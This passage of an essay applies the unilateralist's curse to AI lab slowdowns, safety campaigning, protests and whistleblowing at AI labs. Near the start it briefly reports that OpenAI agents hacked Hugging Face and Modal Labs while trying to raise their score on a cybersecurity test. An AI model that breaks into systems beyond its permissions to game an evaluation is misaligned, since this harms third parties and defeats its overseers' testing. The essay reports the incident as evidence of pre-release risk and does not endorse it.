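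Jackson concludes that governments should assess new models and decide whether companies may release them. In the example, a single assessor with no better judgment than the labs would cut the chance of the dangerous model's release from 42% to 10%, provided that every lab had to obey the assessor.

An assessment just before release would also come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. This happened before any release, while the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A lab therefore takes a risk on everyone's behalf when it trains and tests a powerful model, and its competitors and the public may not know.

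### Slowing down together

Any lab can release a model alone, but a joint slowdown lasts only if all the leading labs hold back, so one refusal can spoil it. Suppose a slowdown would be worth +1 and six labs each judge its value with the same errors as before. Even if all six care only about the common good, there is a 65% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. The most optimistic lab is a danger in both situations, because a lab that thinks its own models are safe is likely to release early and to see no need to slow down.

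A leading lab that slows down alone can still delay the frontier by about as much as its lead, or somewhat more if its rivals had been learning from its work. For example, if a lab six months ahead of its nearest rival stops, the rival catches up after six months. If the lab continues at half speed, the rival catches up after a year, by which time the lab has made six months of progress. In both cases, the most advanced models end up six months behind where they would have been.

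Amodei thinks that if labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Few labs have a lead that long, so they would need to act together to gain that time.

In their July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, lab employees asked for the tools to carry out a slowdown if it became necessary, but not for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei and employees of Thinking Machines were among the signatories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), as was Sutskever (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to that work (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

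The large number of signatories from competing labs suggests that the founders of newer labs share the older labs' worries about the race they joined. It is weaker evidence that any of their companies would slow down, since signing didn't require the companies to do anything.

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which differ in how many others have to cooperate:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
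2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of this cooperation raise legal difficulties and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The evaluators can do their work at Anthropic even if its competitors refuse to admit them. Their presence also helps with the later steps, because a rival is more likely to keep an agreement if somebody independent can report violations. Without that check, each lab has to estimate whether the others are cheating, and a single suspicious lab may abandon the agreement.

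Altman and Musk responded favourably to the plan, but Karpf objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race whose speed he wants to regulate. This is a serious objection to a slowdown that depends on everyone's consent. Amodei says an advantage of the plan is that developers could gain time without giving up their commercial position. A company in fifth place may refuse for that reason, since a limit on everyone's speed would tend to keep it there. The others could win it over by instead limiting how capable models can be, which would let a company that is behind keep advancing until it reached the limit.

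Altman and Brockman's November proposal has this form. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggest perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which Leahy's copy of GPT-2 did badly, as a shared measure. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind, and say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

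Their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Those gaps matter because a shared measure of a model's capability still leaves somebody to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. If each lab judges its own safeguards, the lab that rates its own most favourably will pass the limit first, and the curse will reappear at every limit.

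In his November essay, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He proposed requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, setting speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, and slowing the pace at the frontier. A law can bind a company that would have refused to join a voluntary slowdown, but not one in another country. Amodei continues to oppose a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

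The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In late September, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026), although Amodei credits the White House with agreeing to a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

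Bengio compares the situation with 1946, when the American envoy Bernard Baruch offered to place atomic weapons under international control. Bengio writes that the plan failed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the race. The Soviet Union was able to block the plan alone, and did so partly because Baruch insisted that countries give up their veto over the punishment of violators.

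### Leaving the labs

Bengio has lost confidence that the companies or governments will act in time. In October he asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He acknowledges that employees who stay have more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

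An employee can use the formula for replaceability to estimate the value of staying. Suppose a safety researcher's work is worth +1 compared with leaving the job empty, and there is an 80% chance that the company would hire a replacement whose work was worth +0.5. Staying is then worth +0.6. If Bengio is right that some safety work mainly helps companies ship faster, the value of the researcher's work may be negative, and staying does harm unless the replacement would have done worse. The answer varies by job, so one colleague's decision to stay or leave is only modest evidence for another.

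If many of the most worried employees leave, the company's internal estimates of danger may fall even though the danger has not. Similarly, a vote among laboratories becomes less cautious when the doubtful ones have given up the research. But the people who leave can advise governments, evaluate models from outside or work on safer designs. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR.

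Bengio has founded his own lab, LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. In October he wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month. He rejects other labs' claims to be the only trustworthy ones, but he too believes his lab can follow a more certain path than companies that answer to shareholders. LawZero's lack of shareholders is a real difference that outsiders can verify. His belief that its designs will be safe, and ready in time to matter, is a hopeful founder's estimate, and people with no stake in LawZero should test it as they would Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

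## Public campaigns about extinction risk and the field's shared reputation

An advocate who misjudges a slogan, a protest or a prediction may have less than a day to notice the mistake, while the founder of a misguided lab usually has a year or more. News of the mistake can change how politicians, journalists and the public see everyone who warns about AI, including colleagues who would have advised against what the advocate did.

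### Reputation as a commons

Management researchers have studied the same problem in business. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as a fishery. Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they take one firm's failure as evidence about all of them. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes the same pattern in finance, where outsiders may punish the whole industry after one firm badly violates their expectations.

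Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how accidents at one firm affected the share prices of others in the American chemical industry. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed people, and tracked other chemical firms' share prices for five days after each one. The effect grew after December 1984, when gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Afterwards it cut them by about 1.1%, close to the 1.4% that the firm responsible typically lost over the whole period.

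The loss to other firms became negligible after 1989, when the industry started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Earlier studies had found that members of the programme did not reduce pollution any faster than other firms. Barnett and King think the loss shrank because members were open with the public, giving plant tours, telling neighbours about hazards and organising a quick response when something went wrong. The benefit came from a milder reaction to accidents at member firms. After allowing for that, they found no significant evidence that the programme softened the reaction to accidents elsewhere.

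Nobody has measured how much one campaign group's mistakes harm the others, and the AI safety field has no share price that could be used to measure this. But the field has the features that lead outsiders to judge an industry as a whole. It is small and new, few people could name more than one or two of its organisations, and some of the organisations have confusingly similar names.

A shared reputation can suffer even if nobody misjudges anything. Suppose a stunt would bring one group new members and donations worth 1 but do 5 worth of harm to the field, spread equally over ten groups. The group bears only 0.5 of the harm, so it gains overall while the field as a whole loses 4. This is a negative externality, whereas the unilateralist's curse arises when the group sincerely thinks the stunt will help the cause.

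### Ten organisations and one campaign

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* considers organisations that campaign in good faith. In its example of ten organisations that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that none of them launches a premature campaign is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

In the essay's next scenario, each organisation searches its own plan for flaws, which cuts its error rate from 10% to 7% and raises the chance that nobody launches to 48%. Each then asks outsiders, such as the other organisations, to do the same, which cuts the error rate to 3% and raises the chance that nobody launches to 74%. The table extends the calculation to a larger field.

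| Organisations | No review (10% error) | Internal review (7% error) | Internal and outside review (3% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 74% |
| 20 | 12% | 23% | 54% |
| 30 | 4% | 11% | 40% |

Thirty organisations that review everything are about as likely to avoid the mistake as ten that review nothing. As a movement grows, its members therefore have to keep improving their judgment to stop the risk of the mistake from rising, unless they start deciding together.

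Requiring a partner gives only limited protection. If it takes two of the ten organisations to launch a campaign, at least two will make the same mistake 26% of the time without any review, and about 3% of the time with both kinds of review. This assumes that two people who share a minority view will find each other, which is easy in a field whose members attend the same conferences and write on the same forums.

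The essay also points out that many campaigns are good ideas at the wrong time. The organisations it describes expect that waiting for better science would produce better policies, but that these might come too late. Suppose ten groups each estimate the best date to launch, and their errors have a standard deviation of two years. The earliest estimate will on average be about three years too early. If a launch needs two groups, it will still come about two years too early on average. A group that would launch long before any other should take that as a sign that it is premature, and a longer gap is stronger evidence.

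### Letters, statements and a book

This model fits some campaigns about extinction risk better than others. One person can produce harmful publicity, but a mass movement needs thousands of willing people, and a treaty needs governments. The speaker also matters a great deal, since a warning from a famous computer scientist has a different effect from the same warning from a stranger. The curse is therefore a greater danger for stunts and reckless predictions than for campaigns that depend on persuading many people to join.

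In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no lab did. One lasting effect was PauseAI, an activist group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands two months later. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder.

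In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A joint statement works somewhat like a vote. Its organisers can write whatever they like, but it carries weight only if people with reputations of their own agree to sign, so a damaging text would need the approval of many people. The drawback is that a sentence short enough for all of them to accept gives governments no guidance on what to do.

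In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a more specific statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

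A book needs the agreement of only its authors and a publisher. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Many people in the field think this is far too confident. Hubinger's estimate, for example, was a chance above 10% within a decade. Yet the book put the claim in front of a large audience, many of whom may assume that AI safety researchers in general believe it.

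Lobbying is the least risky form of campaigning on this list, because a lobbyist who handles a meeting badly may lose one politician's goodwill but can learn from the mistake before the next meeting. With a team of three, the British campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred members of parliament from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures.

The biggest surge of public attention came in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. Insiders seem to have done more to cause it than campaigners did. A campaign that starts during such a surge is less likely to be premature in the essay's sense, because many other groups are deciding to act at the same time.

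### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI has local chapters in many countries and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. Both hold legal protests and lobby politicians. Two early volunteers, Guido Reichstadter and another activist, wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". The two founded Stop AI in 2024, and in February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office.

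This resembles the essay's example of two advocates who start a movement that most of their colleagues think unwise. PauseAI US had considered and rejected the tactic, but it could enforce that decision only on its own members. Expelling the most radical volunteers made PauseAI more cautious and left nobody to restrain the people it expelled.

Reichstadter later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. "We are in an emergency," he wrote. "Let us act as if this emergency is real" (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Protesters were using the tactic again at the end of 2026. Pho met Elliot Callender, aged 22, on the tenth day of a strike outside Anthropic (*From hunger strikes to human barricades*,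 2026).

The digital minds essay notes that acting alone can be good on balance when the person who acts bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits. A hunger strike fits this description better than most protests, since the main physical danger is to the striker. But it also puts the field's reputation at some risk, and people less able to withstand a hunger strike may copy it.

Restraint can damage credibility too. Pho describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their reluctance to take drastic measures. Someone who hears advocates warn that humanity may die within a decade, and then sees them writing policy papers, may conclude that they do not really believe it. Campaigners have a good reply, which is that drastic measures may not work, but they have to make it.

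### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after it received what it understood to be a threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, one of the group's co-founders. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* describes a police scanner recording of an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds and had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police and warned AI companies' security teams, though it said it knew of no specific threat. Its statement ended "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought badly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked.

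On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reported. He is also accused of trying to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatening to burn the building down.

Other incidents had less to do with the AI safety field. In July, activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with acetic acid at the site of a future Microsoft data centre, according to *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026). In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to "Burn the Data Centers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Someone who reads only the headlines could easily attribute all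 of these incidents to one movement.

The campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The commentator thezvi wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that "nothing hurts your cause more". Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and after landing she answered questions about a man she had never worked with.

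PauseAI reported in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None called explicitly for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had attended no events and held no role in the group. PauseAI also said that a moderator had begun deleting his messages while banning him, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI said the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would.

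These responses resemble Responsible Care, under which chemical firms explained themselves quickly and in detail after an accident. To prevent trouble, PauseAI US also has its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers turn away protest signs that suggest violence, even by showing blood. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such rules help most when a member causes the trouble, and they may do little when the cause is a stranger who once joined a public chat server.

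Critics blame the groups' rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues, by contrast, that frightened people become more dangerous without an organised movement that offers them company, peaceful things to do and somebody urging restraint.

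Weiss-Blatt and PauseAI could both be partly right. Suppose 10,000 people are deeply alarmed about AI and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning violent in a given year. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of them does. If a campaign doubles the number of alarmed people, the risk stays the same only if the campaign also halves each person's chance of turning violent. Weiss-Blatt thinks campaigns raise both the number of alarmed people and the chance that each turns violent, while PauseAI thinks they substantially lower that chance. One attack by a man on the edge of two groups cannot settle this, particularly as both groups had told him to stop.

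Alarm about AI also comes from sources other than campaigners. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology, and said that ignoring people's concerns can push a few of them to extremes. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) quotes experts who put some of the blame on the industry's own talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can make people desperate.

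### What campaigns do to public opinion

People who advise against public campaigns usually fear that audiences will tire of warnings, that warnings about extinction will distract from harms AI already does, that the subject will become partisan, or that radicals will discredit everyone else. The evidence differs for each of these concerns.

Fatigue is hard to confirm or rule out. A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings were becoming more common. People may have stopped paying attention to the warnings, but they may also have grown used to AI as they started using it at work. The survey also came before the surge of September 2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a French think tank that lobbies on AI risk, cites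 other polls in which people express rising concern when asked about AI, although few name it unprompted as a leading problem.

*Effective AI Outreach* collects American polls from 2023 that show a wide gap between belief in extinction risk and worry about AI. In one, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. In another, 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would lead to extinction. Yet 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

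The clearest evidence concerns the fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms.

Warnings about extinction may still do little to make people act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, published a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how far each harm moved people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) likewise argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation and that campaigners should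 talk about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health.

Participation figures suggest the same. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab described resistance to AI as scattered and local, with nothing yet connecting it the way the climate movement had connected its own causes.

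These findings suggest that most campaigns about extinction risk have had a weak effect, and they count against the fear of a large backlash. The bottleneck essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If it takes that much effort to move opinion a little, a single awkward speech is unlikely to move it far in the wrong direction, though a violent act such as a petrol bomb attack might.

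Campaigning on nearer harms has its own risks for people whose main worry is extinction. A movement that forms around water bills and job losses may accept a settlement that deals only with those issues, or end up serving more experienced political players. A company could even turn public anger into rules that stop its competitors and exempt itself.

The coalition behind the October 2025 statement is an encouraging sign of bipartisan support, since Bannon and Rice probably share few other causes. American senators from both parties have also sponsored a bill to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. The subject could still become partisan, just as climate change became more divisive in the United States once it was one party's cause.

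### Radical flanks

Researchers call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. They disagree about whether it helps or harms the rest of the movement. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that used them, because onlookers identified less with the activists. In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), a faction that used extreme tactics increased support for a more moderate faction of the same movement, which seemed reasonable by comparison.

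*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial in which randomly chosen people read a news article about disruptive climate protests. Reading it raised the share who named the environment among the country's top problems by 13%, from 13% among people who had not read it. Support for policies such as phasing out new petrol cars rose by 3%, from 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. (These changes are probably in percentage points.) The article had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do.

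Whether the audience can tell the factions apart may help reconcile the two experimental results. A moderate group benefits from the contrast with radicals only if people see them as separate groups, and otherwise it shares the blame. Radical flanks therefore do harm when the groups share a reputation, which gives moderates a practical reason to make themselves distinct. This is difficult for PauseAI and Stop AI, whose names are so alike that Goldman's article had to explain the difference. PauseAI and PauseAI US are legally separate, but they will probably get the credit or blame for each other's actions as long as they share a name.

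None of these studies tested campaigns about AI. Almost everyone in Britain had already heard of the climate protesters' cause, but when a movement is still unknown, its most dramatic act may be the only thing people know about it. The experiments also measured reactions to reading about protests, and those reactions may fade within weeks. It would be inexpensive to repeat the experiments with articles about the hunger strikes, the locked doors at OpenAI and a peaceful march, and the campaign groups have the most reason to pay for it.

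### Was silence the larger mistake?

The bottleneck essay argues that the AI safety field has done more harm by keeping quiet than by speaking badly. Its author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 policymakers most influential on AI have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned an AI takeover. American AI governance has roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate, which the essay blames partly on funders and the higher status of research.

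The members who spoke out seem to have achieved something. Forty current members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. Some of that increase would have happened without any campaign, because AI systems became much more capable.

The essay's author discloses an interest, since the think tank does the kind of work the essay says deserves more money. The reply to the fear of backfiring is also weaker than the rest of the argument. The author replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules already flawed, but both could still get worse. A better reply is that the worst failures of advocacy, such as violence, are very different from explaining a risk to an official, and nobody has shown that such explanations commonly backfire.

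Organisations can also read too much into one another's silence, as researchers can with one another's inaction. If each keeps quiet because it thinks the others would disapprove of speaking out, the field may say much less than most of its members think it should.

### Restraint that groups agree on

The argument against silence also applies to some kinds of coordination. The bottleneck essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk, because some feared that officials would dismiss all of it if it mentioned a risk they disagreed with. The author's think tank spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

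Those ten organisations may have had the reverse of the problem in the digital minds example. Suppose naming the risk would help, and each organisation has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If any one of them can veto the sentence, it survives only 35% of the time. If including a sentence takes six votes out of ten, a helpful one survives 99.8% of the time and, at the same error rate, a harmful one gets in about once in 7,000 times. Organisations read the same forums and talk to the same funders, so their errors overlap and a vote would do less well than this, though still much better than a veto.

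Giving up a joint text altogether was also reasonable in that case, because a submission under one organisation's name commits nobody else. According to the same essay, policymakers start to take a problem seriously after several independent people have raised it. A field that agrees on a single message and messenger loses that advantage.

Coordination is much more useful when others cannot escape an act's consequences. Campaign groups could agree not to break the law at protests, not to give indefensible dates for the end of the world, and to tell one another before large public actions. They could also publish their rules, as PauseAI US has done. A group that breaks such an agreement can still act, as Stop AI did, but journalists could compare its conduct with the agreed rules.

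Groups that want different things can sometimes trade. In another example from the digital minds essay, one organisation wants to start a mass movement, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would prefer a slower approach based on expert advice to two campaigns running at once, so they can agree to the slower approach. The deal works only if each believes the other would otherwise go ahead.

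Waiting is the hardest thing to agree on, because those who most want to act will see every postponement as a defeat, and sometimes they will be right. Groups that agree to wait should therefore specify what they are waiting for and set a date to vote again even if it has not happened.

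## Whistleblowing and leaking at AI labs

Campaign groups can discuss their plans freely and agree on rules, but employees who hold secrets often cannot, because asking an outsider for advice may itself break a promise or a law. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, had the same difficulty, and Bostrom and colleagues treat his decision as a hard case for their principle.

### Ellsberg and his peers

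Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, and had helped write the secret history he later leaked. It showed that several presidents had misled the public about the war in Vietnam. He began photocopying its 7,000 pages in 1969 and offered them to members of Congress, including Senator William Fulbright, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, but none would publish the study. In 1971 he shared most of it with a reporter at *The New York Times*. The government failed to persuade the Supreme Court to stop publication, and prosecutors charged Ellsberg with crimes that could have put him in prison for 115 years. A judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

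Bostrom and colleagues concede that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the people with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would probably have concluded that he should keep quiet. They therefore suggest widening the group to include outsiders.

There are good reasons to widen the group in this case. The government gave clearances to people it trusted to keep secrets, and their careers depended on keeping them, so a vote among them would have leaned toward silence. The soldiers and Vietnamese civilians who bore the consequences of the war had no access. But outsiders could not judge a study they had never seen, and the people who came closest to representing them, the members of Congress whom Ellsberg approached, did not publish it. A would-be leaker who imagines how the public would vote is therefore still relying on a private estimate of what strangers would think.

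It is safer for a leaker to also consult people who know the subject but have nothing to lose by speaking, such as retired officials or, for an AI lab, former employees and outside researchers. Choosing them before hearing their opinions would prevent the leaker from picking only those who agree.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers seems to have done little damage. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. Ellsberg had lowered the risk by holding back the four volumes on peace negotiations.

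### What colleagues' silence is worth

Ellsberg's peers may not have opposed the leak as much as their silence suggests, because anyone who spoke risked prison. Suppose an AI lab employee is 75% sure, from her own analysis, that disclosing something would do good. Twenty colleagues have seen the same files and stayed silent, and each had a 75% chance of judging the question correctly. If every colleague who favored disclosure would have spoken, the formula for silence as evidence would reduce her confidence to about one in a billion. If each colleague who favored disclosure had a 2% chance of speaking, her confidence would fall only to 71%.

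| Chance that a colleague who favours disclosure speaks | Chance that disclosure is good, after 20 silences |
|---|---|
| 2% | 71% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

At 2%, about 109 silent colleagues would bring her back to even odds. One colleague who speaks out is as much evidence for disclosure as those 109 silences are against it, because in this model only people who judge disclosure right speak. She should therefore give far more weight to a colleague who speaks than to one who stays silent, unless the speaker has some other motive.

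People at AI labs describe this kind of silence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but that "I hear the same people express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. These people were already worried, so they may notice private fears more readily than private confidence.

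A firing can silence other employees even when the reason for it is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that colleagues draw their own conclusions. A lab that makes its employees afraid can no longer cite their silence as evidence that its work is safe.

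Fear counters the curse, but it also prevents most beneficial disclosures. If all 20 employees published whenever their own analysis favoured it, a harmful disclosure would almost certainly happen. If fear cut each employee's chance of acting on a favourable analysis to 2%, a harmful disclosure would happen about 10% of the time, but a beneficial one would happen only 26% of the time. When employees can leak anonymously, they have less to fear, so their restraint is better evidence against disclosure, but the curse is also stronger.

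### Four kinds of disclosure

How cautious an insider should be depends on who receives the information and whether anyone can undo the disclosure. The word "leak" covers acts that differ greatly in both respects.

Someone who resigns and issues a public warning mainly gives the public an opinion. The former employer can answer it, other insiders can support or contradict it, and the speaker can correct it. The speaker bears much of the loss, giving up a job and sometimes a fortune. No single warning settles what governments or labs will do, so a series of warnings is more like a vote than a lone decision. A warning that turns out to be badly wrong can still damage the AI safety field's shared reputation.

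An employee who reports to a regulator tells a few officials, who can question the company, ask for more evidence or do nothing. If the report is mistaken, the main harms are an unnecessary investigation and some strain at work. Reporting to a regulator is usually the easiest of the four acts to undo.

Giving documents to the press is riskier. Journalists can check the documents and remove dangerous details, and the source may still persuade them to hold back until they publish, but nobody can withdraw the information afterwards. A source turned down by a careful editor can also try a less careful one. Bostrom and colleagues cite the documents leaked by WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden as cases in which one willing newsroom is enough for publication.

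Releasing technical secrets or model weights is the hardest act to undo, and the recipients include criminals, hostile governments and rival labs. It also does little to expose wrongdoing, since weights contain no record of what managers knew or whether they ignored a warning. Someone might still do it for the common good, for example because they fear that one company will become too powerful. If 50 employees could copy a model's weights and each independently had a 1% chance of deciding to leak them, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would. Labs therefore have a strong reason to limit the number of people who can copy weights. This reasoning does not justify stopping employees from describing a danger to a regulator.

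Confidentiality agreements often don't account for these differences. An agreement that forbids all four acts equally may deter people from the safest ones, and it gives someone already determined to leak little reason to choose a less harmful method.

### When philosophers think disclosure is justified

Philosophers have proposed conditions for justified whistleblowing, mostly without the unilateralist's curse in mind. Richard De George, writing about companies in the early 1980s, held that an employee may go public if a product or policy threatens serious harm to the public and the employee has told a superior, then tried every other channel inside the firm. In his view, going public becomes a duty if the employee also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure will lead to the necessary changes.

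Other philosophers have focused on state secrets. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar argues that a disclosure should rest on clear and convincing evidence that officials have abused their authority, reveal no more than necessary, and not threaten public safety out of proportion to its benefits. He also argues that officials who disclose secrets should identify themselves. Eric Boot regards leaking classified information as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because the leaker breaks a promise and overrides a democratic decision about who controls the information. He thinks grave government wrongdoing can justify a leak if the leaker has no better way to address it and takes steps to limit the harm.

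Candice Delmas comes closest to the concern behind the curse. In a 2015 article, she calls government whistleblowing a form of political vigilantism because the leaker takes over a decision that belongs to others. She thinks it can be justified if the leaker acts within limits and reveals something the public ought to know and debate.

| Condition | Who proposes it | Effect on the curse |
|---|---|---|
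| Serious harm or wrongdoing | De George, Sagar, Boot | Small, because the insider still estimates the harm alone |
| Evidence that would convince others | De George, Sagar | Large, because the case no longer depends on a private estimate |
| Other channels first | De George, Boot | Large if the people consulted have their own evidence and can answer freely |
| Limited disclosure and limited harm | Sagar, Delmas, Boot | Makes a mistake less damaging but no less likely |
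| A good chance of success | De George | Little, because an over-optimistic insider will overrate this too |
| The insider gives their name | Sagar | Some, because it deters people with weak cases, though also some with strong ones |

De George requires documents only for a duty to go public, not for permission to do so. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to require them before an insider is even permitted to do anything irreversible. A person who resigns and warns the public can reasonably rely on De George's weaker test for permission, because others can still examine the claim before anyone acts on it.

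Conditions for justified whistleblowing that require wrongdoing fit AI labs poorly, because a company can build something dangerous while obeying the law and its own policies. An employee could then have excellent evidence of danger but none of wrongdoing. De George's condition of serious harm covers that case. Boot's objection about democratic decisions is weaker for a private company, since no legislature chose what it keeps secret, but leaking secrets that would help attackers is dangerous whoever owns them.

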